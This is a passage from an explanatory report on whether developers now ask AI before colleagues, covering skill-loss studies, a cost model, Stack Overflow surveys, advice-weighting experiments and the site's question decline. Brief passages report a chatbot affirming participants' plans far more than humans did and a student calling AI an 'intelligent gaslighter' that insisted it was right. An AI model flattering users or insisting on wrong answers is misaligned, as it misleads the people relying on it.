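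Earlier alarms about technology give some reason to be cautious about this one. A famous experiment seemed to show that people remember less when they expect to be able to look the information up, but other researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce parts of it. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' skills. AI might be different, as Margondai and colleagues explain, because a calculator does the arithmetic and leaves the student to work out what to calculate, while an AI model can do both. Frank Nagle, one of the researchers on the Copilot study, told MIT Sloan that schools still teach arithmetic to children who will own calculators. The calculator studies are therefore most reassuring for programmers who learn the basics before they delegate them to AI.

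Experiments on learning with AI have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews one in which about a thousand school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chat assistant later scored 17% lower on an unaided exam than those without one, while those whose assistant gave hints showed no detectable loss. In another, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked.

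Fan's main point is that nobody could currently detect a population-wide loss of skill if there were one. AI companies have records of millions of conversations but do not test what their users can do without AI. Researchers who run such tests reach about a thousand people at most. The lack of measured harm is therefore weak evidence that programmers are keeping their skills, though it is still a good reason not to announce that they are losing them.

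### When asking AI first is the cheaper choice

Even if Ines trusts Tomas more than any assistant, she may have good reason to ask the assistant first. Let *c* be the time an answer costs, *p* the probability that it is right, and *L* the time she loses if it is wrong and she doesn't notice. Then

expected cost = c + (1 − p)L

Suppose the assistant takes 1 minute and is right 85% of the time. A conversation with Tomas takes 20 minutes, ten of hers and ten of his, and he is right 95% of the time. On average, asking the assistant costs 1 + 0.15L minutes and asking Tomas costs 20 + 0.05L. If a mistake would waste an hour, the assistant costs 10 minutes and Tomas costs 23. If it would waste an eight-hour day, the assistant costs 73 minutes and Tomas costs 44. The two are equal when

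L = (20 − 1) / (0.95 − 0.85) = 190 minutes

Ines should therefore ask the assistant about small things and Tomas about anything where a hidden mistake would cost more than about three hours. That limit moves a long way when the numbers change:

| Change to the example | AI is cheaper until a mistake costs |
|---|---|
| No change | 190 minutes |
| A better model is right 90% of the time | 380 minutes |
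| A better model is right 94% of the time | 1,900 minutes |
| The model is right 85% of the time, but a two-minute test catches 80% of wrong answers from either source | 950 minutes |
| The question is about the firm's own systems, and the model is right 30% of the time | 29 minutes |

Once the assistant is right as often as Tomas, it is cheaper no matter how much a mistake costs. The test helps because it reduces unnoticed errors to 3% for the assistant and 1% for Tomas, so his advantage shrinks from ten percentage points to two. (This ignores the time needed to replace an answer that fails the test.) Anthropic's engineers seem to reason this way. They tend to delegate work they can check easily, and one called Claude amazing wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".

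The calculation leaves out what Ines would have learned. If Tomas's explanation would save her 30 minutes over the next year and the assistant's answer would save her nothing, asking Tomas is the better choice at any value of L. An assistant can explain things too, so only the difference in learning counts, but here a difference of 19 minutes is enough to favor Tomas. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes how following advice that is usually right is rational every time, yet removes the practice through which people become experts.

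It also leaves out what Tomas, or later readers of a public answer, would have gained. Ines has little reason to count these benefits when she is in a hurry.

The share of wrong answers that Ines catches depends partly on her skill. If she loses practice and catches 40% of wrong answers instead of 80%, the limit in the table falls from 950 minutes to about 317. She should then ask Tomas more often, but she may not realise it because she does not see the errors she misses.

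## Do developers now ask AI before they ask people?

Most programmers now ask AI technical questions, and many of the less experienced ones ask it first. It is harder to show that they used to ask people these questions, because a programmer who asks AI about an error message might otherwise have searched Google. Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which programmers describe their own habits. The largest are from Stack Overflow, which has a commercial interest in the results.

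### Where programmers look for answers

Stack Overflow collected 30,903 responses to its 2026 survey and published the results in October. Of the 16,664 people who answered a question about where they look for answers, 83% search online and 70% ask an AI agent, according to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). At least 53% therefore do both, but the replies don't show which they try first. Search engines also now often put an AI-written answer above the links, so a programmer who searches online and reads only that answer has in effect asked AI.

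In another part of the survey, 72% said they look to colleagues for specific answers, compared with 63% for the code and 60% for documentation. The 72% for colleagues and the 70% for AI come from different questions, so they don't show that colleagues are still slightly ahead. A developer who asks an assistant how to convert a date and asks a colleague why the firm's invoices carry two dates could count towards both figures.

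Research on programmers at work shows a similar division. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026) describes professionals who treated AI tools as an extension of web search. Some went to people when the question was about a particular program. One contacted a fellow maintainer on Discord to find out which part of the code was causing a problem, and another passed a problem to colleagues who knew more about it.

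AI is also starting to answer questions about particular programs. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), by the training and consulting firm Ardan Labs, reports from Stack Overflow's data that 59.4% use AI for straightforward technical questions and 49.7% use it to understand an unfamiliar codebase. An agent can read all of Tomas's code, so it can answer some questions that only he could have answered in 2015, but not those that depend on his tacit knowledge.

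So far, AI seems to have replaced more questions to websites than to colleagues. In the 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions, but there is no comparable figure for questions to colleagues.

### Who goes to AI first

In a smaller survey designed with OpenAI, Stack Overflow asked almost 900 people directly where they turn first when they want to learn something. It ran the survey in February 2026 and reported the results in March. *Domain expertise still wanted* puts the share who turn to AI first at 36% of early-career developers and 39% of mid-career developers. Experienced developers start with documentation (30%) about as often as with AI (29%).

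More than 60% of less experienced developers start somewhere other than AI, although the company's article describes them as "mostly turning to AI first". AI may still be their most common starting point. The question was about learning, which can mean anything from solving one problem to studying a whole language. The article gives no figure for people who ask a colleague first. The sample probably leans towards AI users, since the company invited participants through a blog post called *Are you learning with AI?* (2026).

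In the 2025 annual survey (Stack Overflow, 2025), about 6,060 people, or one in eight of everyone who took it, said they search for answers mostly with AI. The survey reports this as 54.1%, but that is a share of the 11,202 people who did at least one part of their work mostly with AI. Many of the others skipped the question, so the true share is probably higher than one in eight, though well below half.

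Unlike the figures above, a small field study at the German software company SAP compared AI with colleagues. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues followed 22 employees at two sites in California for four days. Most were developers, with five to ten years of experience on average. Before the study began, the participants rated two statements on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). They tended to agree that they turn to AI for feedback more quickly than to teammates (median 4), but to disagree that AI's feedback is more helpful for solving the problem at hand (median 2).

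The participants rated the same statements at the end of ordinary working days during the study. The median for turning to AI more quickly was again 4, but the median for AI being more helpful rose to 3 (undecided). People may rate AI better when they think about a particular day than when they give a general opinion. With so few participants, though, a handful of changed answers could have moved the median.

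Brandebusemeyer and colleagues conclude that asking AI takes less effort than asking a teammate, but that teammates' feedback is still somewhat better. They cite interviews and observations by Stray and colleagues, in which developers used AI for quick answers without disturbing anyone but considered their coworkers' answers more reliable. This fits the earlier calculation, in which Ines does best by asking the assistant small questions and Tomas high-stakes ones.

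The SAP result is the most direct evidence available, but it is limited. The participants were volunteers in a study about AI tools, and on average they had used such tools for only six to twelve months. In the controlled sessions they used GitHub Copilot, set by default to GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so developers may now rate AI's feedback more highly. The statements were also about feedback, which suggests comments on work in progress more than answers to factual questions.

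### How much programmers trust the answers

In the 2026 survey, Stack Overflow also asked how much people trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work. It received 14,304 replies:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
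| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The company added up the four answers that express any trust and announced that more than 87% of respondents had "some level of trust" in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures aren't comparable, because the company had changed both the question and the possible answers.

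In 2025 Stack Overflow asked people how much they trusted the *accuracy* of AI output, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". About 33% trusted it, including 3.1% who trusted it highly, and 46% distrusted it. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) quotes the company as giving both 29% and 33% for trust in 2025, so the 31% figure is a third version.

Suppose that in both years Ines thinks AI is often wrong and uses it only where a quick test will catch the mistakes. In 2025 she ticks "somewhat distrust" and joins the 46%. In 2026 the closest answer to her view is that she trusts AI when she can easily verify the output, so she joins the 87% even though her opinion has not changed.

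The same table could also support the opposite conclusion. Only 22.9% trust AI for many tasks, whether or not those include important decisions. By that definition, trust fell from 33% to 23% in a year, though this comparison is no better than the company's.

The largest group in the table (48%) relies on AI without really trusting it. These people check an answer before acting on it, and they trust that check rather than the AI.

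Stack Overflow also surveys a different population each time, so its results can't show how any one developer's views change (Vella and Blincoe, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, 2026). About two-thirds of respondents answered the trust question in 2025, but fewer than half did in 2026. Even the growth in AI use is hard to measure exactly, because in 2026 Stack Overflow reworded its question about AI use and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026).

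Very few developers trusted AI highly in 2025, and very few trusted it with important decisions in 2026, but most developers used it anyway. The results for each year are more useful when read separately.

### When developers would still ask a person

Another much-quoted result from 2025 is that 75% of developers would ask a person when they don't trust AI's answer. Stack Overflow had asked them to imagine a future in which AI can do most coding tasks, and to choose the situations in which they would still want another person's help. The 29,163 people who replied chose as follows:

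| Situation | Share |
|---|---|
| They don't trust AI's answers | 75.3% |
| They have ethical or security concerns about code | 61.7% |
| They want to understand something fully | 61.3% |
| They want to learn best practices | 58.1% |
| They are stuck and can't explain the problem | 54.6% |
| They need help with complex or unfamiliar code | 49.8% |
| They want to compare different solutions | 44.1% |
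| They need quick help with troubleshooting | 27.5% |
| They don't expect to need people's help any more | 4.3% |

Stack Overflow later presented this as current behavior in material for business leaders, saying that 75% of developers who don't trust AI's output "turn to other humans". The survey did not measure that. A developer who doubts an assistant's answer today may read the documentation, run a test or ask a different AI model, and the question did not include these options.

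Developers would understandably want a person's help when they don't trust AI, so the differences further down the table are more informative. More than twice as many would ask a person to help them understand something fully as would ask for quick troubleshooting help. They seem ready to stop asking each other about small problems, but almost none expect to do without each other's help entirely. If they are right, Tomas will get fewer but harder questions.

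### Who answers these surveys

Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, as Our World in Data notes, so programmers who have stopped using the site are less likely to see the survey. In 2025, 82% of respondents visited Stack Overflow at least several times a month, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). Most of these visitors probably only read, since so few people still post questions there.

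This kind of selection can greatly distort the results. Suppose 70 of every 100 programmers ask AI first and the other 30 start with websites or people. If a fifth of the first group and half of the second answer the survey, it gets 14 replies from the first and 15 from the second. Only 48% of respondents would then ask AI first, although the true figure is 70%. Responses fell from about 49,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026. If the people who stopped responding were mainly those who had switched to AI, the distortion is getting worse.

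A survey can reduce this bias. JetBrains, which sells code editors, surveys its own customers but also recruits respondents through paid advertisements and referrals, and uses those respondents' replies as a baseline for weighting its customers' answers. Weighting can't remove all of the bias, because people who click on an advertisement for a survey about programming have also chosen to take part.

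Surveys by other organisations give some idea of which results hold up:

- **Use of AI.** *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) found a pattern of daily use similar to Stack Overflow's, with very few respondents who did not use AI at all. The researchers declined to compare the numbers directly because the questions and the selection of respondents differed.
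- **Distrust.** In a 2025 survey by Solidity, a programming language for blockchains, 88% of developers used AI at least monthly and 45% distrusted its output. Stack Overflow's figure for distrust that year was 46%.
- **Trust in code.** *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that 44.5% of the practitioners surveyed mostly or completely trusted AI-generated code that nobody had modified. This is well above the 6.6% who trust AI with important decisions in Stack Overflow's survey, but trusting a piece of code is a weaker commitment.
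- **General attitude.** In Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), which had 5,463 respondents, 49% felt positive about AI and 42% felt negative. In Stack Overflow's survey of the same year, 62% had a favourable attitude to using AI tools at work and about 22% an unfavourable one.

Across the surveys, nearly all developers use AI and many doubt it. The exact proportions depend on the wording of the questions and on who replies. The Devographics question, for example, was about AI in general, and a developer may like her coding agent but still worry about what AI will do to her career.

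Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells companies a private knowledge platform, and it licenses its archive of answers as data that can improve "AI performance and trust". Both products look more valuable if developers use AI heavily but still need knowledge that people have checked. In *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), the company wrote that its survey results validated its vision of providing such knowledge. In *Building trust to scale AI*, a McKinsey interview, its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, cited the survey's finding that trust had fallen and argued that the value of AI tools depends on the information they consume. OpenAI, the partner in the February survey, has an interest in showing that people learn with AI.

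However, the company's interest has not pushed its headlines in one direction. In 2025 it announced that trust was at an all-time low, and in 2026 that trust had soared. Both announcements were more dramatic than the tables they were based on. The company publishes those tables and each respondent's anonymous answers, so anyone can check the headlines. The tables are reasonable evidence of what Stack Overflow's users say they do, but the company's interpretations deserve less weight.

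### First stop and final authority

Programmers who start with AI usually consult other sources as well. In the February survey, only 1% used AI alone to learn. Of the others, 58% combined it with documentation and 50% with Stack Overflow. In the 2025 annual survey, 35% visited Stack Overflow after running into problems with AI's answers. In 2026, 16% were visiting it more often to check where those answers came from, and 93% of those asked considered it at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources.

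*I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* (2025), a small study of developers working on privacy questions, suggests that the source people find most useful is not always the one they trust most. In the study, 22 participants rated AI assistants very or extremely useful, and 20 said the same of online sources. But seven preferred online sources, mainly because they trusted them most, and 17 imagined using the two together. One participant thought AI had started to replace expert advice and said, "I think before, we relied on experts more."

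The evidence partly supports the claim that developers now ask AI the questions they used to ask people. Many turn to AI before their colleagues, especially for small questions. But many of these questions used to go to search engines and websites, and developers still say they want people's help with questions about their own systems and with answers they doubt. Their habits alone do not show that they have lost trust in human experts.

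Even so, a colleague's final say may matter less than it seems if developers ask for it only when they doubt the AI's answer. Suppose Ines asks the assistant 100 questions and it gets 15 wrong. She notices five of the mistakes, and Tomas corrects them. She can truthfully say in a survey that she trusts Tomas more than the assistant. But she has acted on 95 of the assistant's answers, including ten wrong ones that Tomas never heard about. In the 2025 survey, 66% of developers complained of AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and such answers are the least likely to raise doubt.

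A developer's ability to notice mistakes may come to depend on AI. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* reports interviews with 20 practitioners, 19 of whom said they built up their own understanding before giving AI unfamiliar work. Fifteen did so by asking AI for explanations, while six consulted documentation or other references. An explanation from AI can be good, and developers can test what they learn from it. But if the explanation and the code contain the same mistake, a developer may see no reason to ask a colleague.

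## Do people weigh AI advice above advice from human experts?

People often accept AI advice that is wrong, and in several experiments they gave a machine's advice more weight than another ordinary person's. There is much less evidence that they prefer AI to a human expert. Most of the evidence comes from puzzles, forecasts and medical cases, where researchers can plant wrong advice and see who follows it.

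### How researchers measure deference

In the usual experiment, a participant estimates something, receives advice and estimates again. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice. Suppose Ines estimates that moving customer records to a new database will take 10 days. An assistant suggests 20, and she settles on 16. The weight is (16 − 10) / (20 − 10), or 0.6, because she moved 60% of the way towards the advice.

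This doesn't show that she favours AI, since she might have moved as far for advice from anyone. Researchers therefore give two groups the same advice but tell each group it came from a different source. If people who think the 20 days came from a senior engineer move their estimate from 10 days to only 14, they give the advice a weight of 0.4. The difference of 0.2 comes from what people believe about the source.

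A high weight isn't necessarily a mistake either. If the adviser knows about as much as Ines, she should usually average the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5, because their errors partly cancel out. People typically move only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice, according to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). An expert's advice has no such fixed weight, because the right weight depends on how much more the expert knows.

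For questions without a numerical answer, which include most programming questions, researchers measure reliance by counting how often people adopt a wrong answer, or measure trust by asking people to rate the advice. Either way, they usually test whether people give up their own answer for the AI's. The fear about expertise is instead that a developer will take an AI assistant's word over a human expert's when the expert is right.

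### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before chat assistants existed, psychologists studied advice from statistical models and reached two conclusions that seem to conflict.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play admissions officers and predict how well business students had done on their course. A statistical model also predicted how well the same students had done. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, some saw their own, some saw both, and some neither. Each participant then chose whether the model's next ten predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

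In the studies that used this task, people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Their confidence in it averaged 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues called this reluctance to use the model *algorithm aversion*. They found it again when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, although people's errors there were almost twice the model's.

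Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Participants who thought it came from an algorithm gave the advice an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people. Participants also gave more weight to algorithmic advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for romantic attraction, and on average the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

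The main difference is that Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model's results either preferred it or had no clear preference. People seem to expect too much of a machine at first. In one version of the airline task, those who had seen no results thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly.

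People's choices also depend on who the alternative is. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had seen no results. 88% bet on the algorithm when the alternative was another participant, and 66% did when it was their own judgement.

None of these people was choosing between an algorithm and an expert. In older experiments that did include experts, people relied more on the humans. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Önkal and others, in which human advice influenced people's forecasts more than advice from a statistical method. Logg and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron, in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation of an operation more often than a computer's. They may have been right to do so, since doctors then usually gave better medical advice than computers.

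Professionals can rely too little on advice from any source. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts as part of their jobs. They gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm. As a result, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary people who received the algorithm's advice. Likewise, a senior engineer who dismisses an AI assistant's suggestion may be just as likely to dismiss a colleague's.

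### Comparing AI answers with people's answers

The models in those experiments produced a number with little or no explanation. A chat assistant explains its advice in fluent prose, and readers may judge the advice by how well it is written instead of by the facts.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir and colleagues (2024) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to an early version of ChatGPT and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. They then showed 12 programmers some of these answers beside human ones. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, often because those answers were thorough and well written, and they overlooked errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. The 52% error rate no longer applies, because models have become far more accurate. The programmers still usually preferred the human answer, so the study does not show that they had stopped trusting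 each other.

Patients may find it harder to judge an answer. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 300 people without medical expertise rate answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform. The rest came from a language model, and physicians had sorted these into accurate and inaccurate. Participants rated the accurate AI answers as more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'.

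The participants could not reliably tell which answers came from doctors, so their ratings reflect what they thought of the answers more than how much they trust doctors. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* adds that doctors on such platforms usually volunteer their time and may not give their best answers. It would be fairer to compare the AI with a doctor who had examined the patient, just as Tomas is a better source than a stranger on a forum who has never seen the accounts export.

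In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Those with an adviser knew whether it was supposed to be ChatGPT or a person, and they rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by almost a full standard deviation.

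But the human advisers were not experts on charities, and they put in less effort, writing about 65 words per conversation compared with ChatGPT's 525. The chatbot was also more agreeable. By one measure, it affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, while the human advisers did so in 47%.

The higher trust made no detectable difference to how much people donated. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. When ChatGPT and the human advisers suggested an amount, it was almost the same, about £36, so the experiment can't show whose advice people would follow if the two disagreed.

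### Accepting wrong answers

In some experiments, researchers plant wrong AI answers to see whether people catch them. Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

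In their first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. The results were:

| Situation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No access to AI | 45.8% |
| Access to AI that gave the correct answer | 71.0% |
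| Access to AI that gave the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People with access were also more confident, at 77% compared with 65%, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

When participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", but the figure overstates how often people gave up their own judgement. More than half of the answers were wrong even without AI, and the AI's wrong answer was the one people were most likely to think of themselves. Someone who already believes that the ball costs 10 cents in the bat-and-ball puzzle does not give up their judgement when ChatGPT gives the same answer. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% with a faulty AI available is a better measure of the harm, although it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

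In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong AI answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of the correct ones. Dietvorst's participants, by contrast, rejected a good model after seeing it make mistakes. One likely reason is that they had to choose one forecaster for all ten predictions, while a person using a chat assistant can judge each answer separately.

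Programmers often get this kind of feedback because a crash shows them that their code is wrong, so they should catch more mistakes than people who solve puzzles without being told the results. The feedback doesn't help when faulty code runs without crashing, such as a data import that changes "José" to "Jos".

Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers deliberately chose a language model that nearly always got these details wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask for AI advice declined only 3%. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from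 28% to 10%, while the average confidence rating rose from 30 to 76.

Financial incentives helped only a little. When participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared without participants asking for it, as AI summaries now do above search results.

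Everyday use is less dangerous than these numbers suggest, because the newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues checked answered most of the questions correctly. The result still matters for programmers, because "I don't know" often sends Ines to Tomas. If a plausible answer is always on the screen, she may never ask him.

Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues included a human adviser in their experiments. A confident colleague who gave the same wrong answers might have misled people just as often, so the experiments show that people deferred to AI over their own judgement, but not whether they would defer to it over an expert's.

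### When the person receiving the advice is an expert

Medical experiments show that experts accept wrong AI advice too, though experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists classified correctly:

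| Experience | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column, so the harm from wrong suggestions may not account for the whole gap. But very experienced radiologists would surely have got more than 45.5% right without the wrong suggestions. After the first ten, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, which is a high rate for a tool that a hospital would use.

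Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which AI-trained doctors could choose to consult a language model. One group's model gave some wrong recommendations and the other's did not. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that doctors with the error-free model scored 84.9% and the others 14 percentage points lower. It attributes the difference to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI. The trial measured the harm from bad advice, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better without AI.

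Other doctors have made too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six written cases and let half the doctors use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model must have rejected good suggestions or failed to get them out of it.

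A trial in real clinics also found no sign that doctors copied an AI's conclusions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who did not. A classification program could hardly tell the two sets apart. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors usually reached the same conclusions.

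So experts sometimes rely on AI too much and sometimes too little. The same is probably true of senior programmers, but they can usually test a suggestion before it causes harm.

### Confidence in AI and critical thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. The workers described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI in their jobs. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do the task, and more when they were more confident in their own ability. Many also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to checking the AI's output and fitting it into their work.

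This survey can't show that AI makes workers think less, though people often cite it as proof. Workers may trust AI most with routine tasks, such as rewording an email, that never needed much thought. They were also judging their own thinking from memory. The survey does suggest that errors will get through where workers are most confident in the AI, because they check its work least there. It did not compare that confidence with confidence in human experts.

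Some software engineering students kept relying on AI without being confident in it. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes two who got stuck and responded by using more AI. One could not work out a mistake alone and got an explanation from a newer model. The other let AI write unfamiliar parts of a project, such as the database, and could no longer tell whether it was on the right track. A third student called AI an "intelligent gaslighter" because it could be very helpful but insisted that it was right. These individual accounts show that students can defer to AI without trusting it much, though not how common this is. A student who can't judge the code and has nobody else to ask at midnight may follow the AI because there is no better option.

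### Has AI reduced trust in human experts?

None of these studies measured people's trust in experts before and after they started using AI, so none shows that AI has reduced that trust. Higher trust in AI would not show this either, because trust in one source can change without affecting trust in another. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's mistakes lost confidence in the model but did not become more confident in human forecasts. Similarly, Ines could come to trust an assistant more without trusting Tomas less.

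To test whether using AI changes how programmers judge a colleague's advice, researchers could give an AI assistant to randomly chosen teams for six months and withhold it from others. Before and after, they would show the programmers pairs of conflicting answers, one from an experienced colleague and one from an AI, with the colleague right in half of the pairs. If the teams with the assistant came to reject more of the colleague's correct answers than the other teams did, they would have lost trust that the colleague deserved. If they came to reject more of the colleague's wrong answers but no more of the correct ones, they would have become better at judging advice.

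## Did AI cause the collapse of Stack Overflow?

AI tools probably caused most of the fall in the number of questions posted on Stack Overflow since the end of 2022. But nearly half of the total drop from the site's busiest month came before then, when ChatGPT didn't yet exist. The careful estimates of ChatGPT's effect cover only about its first six months, when programmers were still posting tens of thousands of questions a month.

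### From 207,000 questions a month to 969

Anyone can count the questions on Stack Overflow with the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the site's database. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, published these yearly totals from it in August 2026:

| Year | New questions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 | |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | −14% in two years |
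| 2019 | 1,755,877 | −6% |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | +6% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −28% in two years |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

Stack Overflow's busiest month was March 2014, with about 207,000 questions. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, gives 109,120 questions for November 2022, the month that ended with the release of ChatGPT. It gives 1,019 for August 2026 and 969 for September.

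These figures count new questions, not visits. Programmers and AI companies can still read the site's archive of about 24 million questions. Stack Overflow accepts that AI has changed what developers do. Its head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), disputes only the conclusion that the company and its knowledge are disappearing.

### Why the published counts disagree

Published counts of Stack Overflow questions for December 2025 range from 3,314 (PPC Land) to 4,166 (KIberblick). Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862, and Malouf gives 3,607. The counts differ partly because the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions. Users and moderators keep deleting posts long after a month ends, so its count for that month usually shrinks. In January 2025, Slashdot's *StackOverflow Usage Plummets as AI Chatbots Rise* put the fall since November 2022 at 76%, which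 implies about 26,000 questions for December 2024. By August 2026, the count for that month was 17,938.

Deletion can't explain why some counts later rose:

| Month | Counted in August 2026 | Counted in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |

Stack Overflow may have restored some deleted questions or changed what the tool includes, but neither PPC Land nor KIberblick identifies a cause. The differences between the counts are large enough to reverse a short-term trend. In August, PPC Land reported that questions had risen by a third between June and July 2026, but the October count shows a fall of almost a third between the same months. The long decline looks the same in all of these counts, and it is probably steeper than they suggest, because users and moderators have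 had more time to delete questions from the older months.

Some reports also repeat old percentages. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reported in July 2026 that questions had fallen by nearly 76% since ChatGPT's launch, the same figure Slashdot gave eighteen months earlier. By June 2026, questions had fallen by more than 98%.

### Comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites

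A fall after November 2022 does not show that ChatGPT caused it, since questions were falling anyway. To separate the two, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, used difference-in-differences. They counted the posts on Stack Overflow each week, both questions and answers, and compared them with four other technical question-and-answer sites:

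- Mathematics Stack Exchange, for university-level mathematics
- MathOverflow, for research mathematics
- the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow
- Segmentfault, a Chinese site for programmers

They chose the mathematics sites because the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at advanced mathematics, and the other two because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China.

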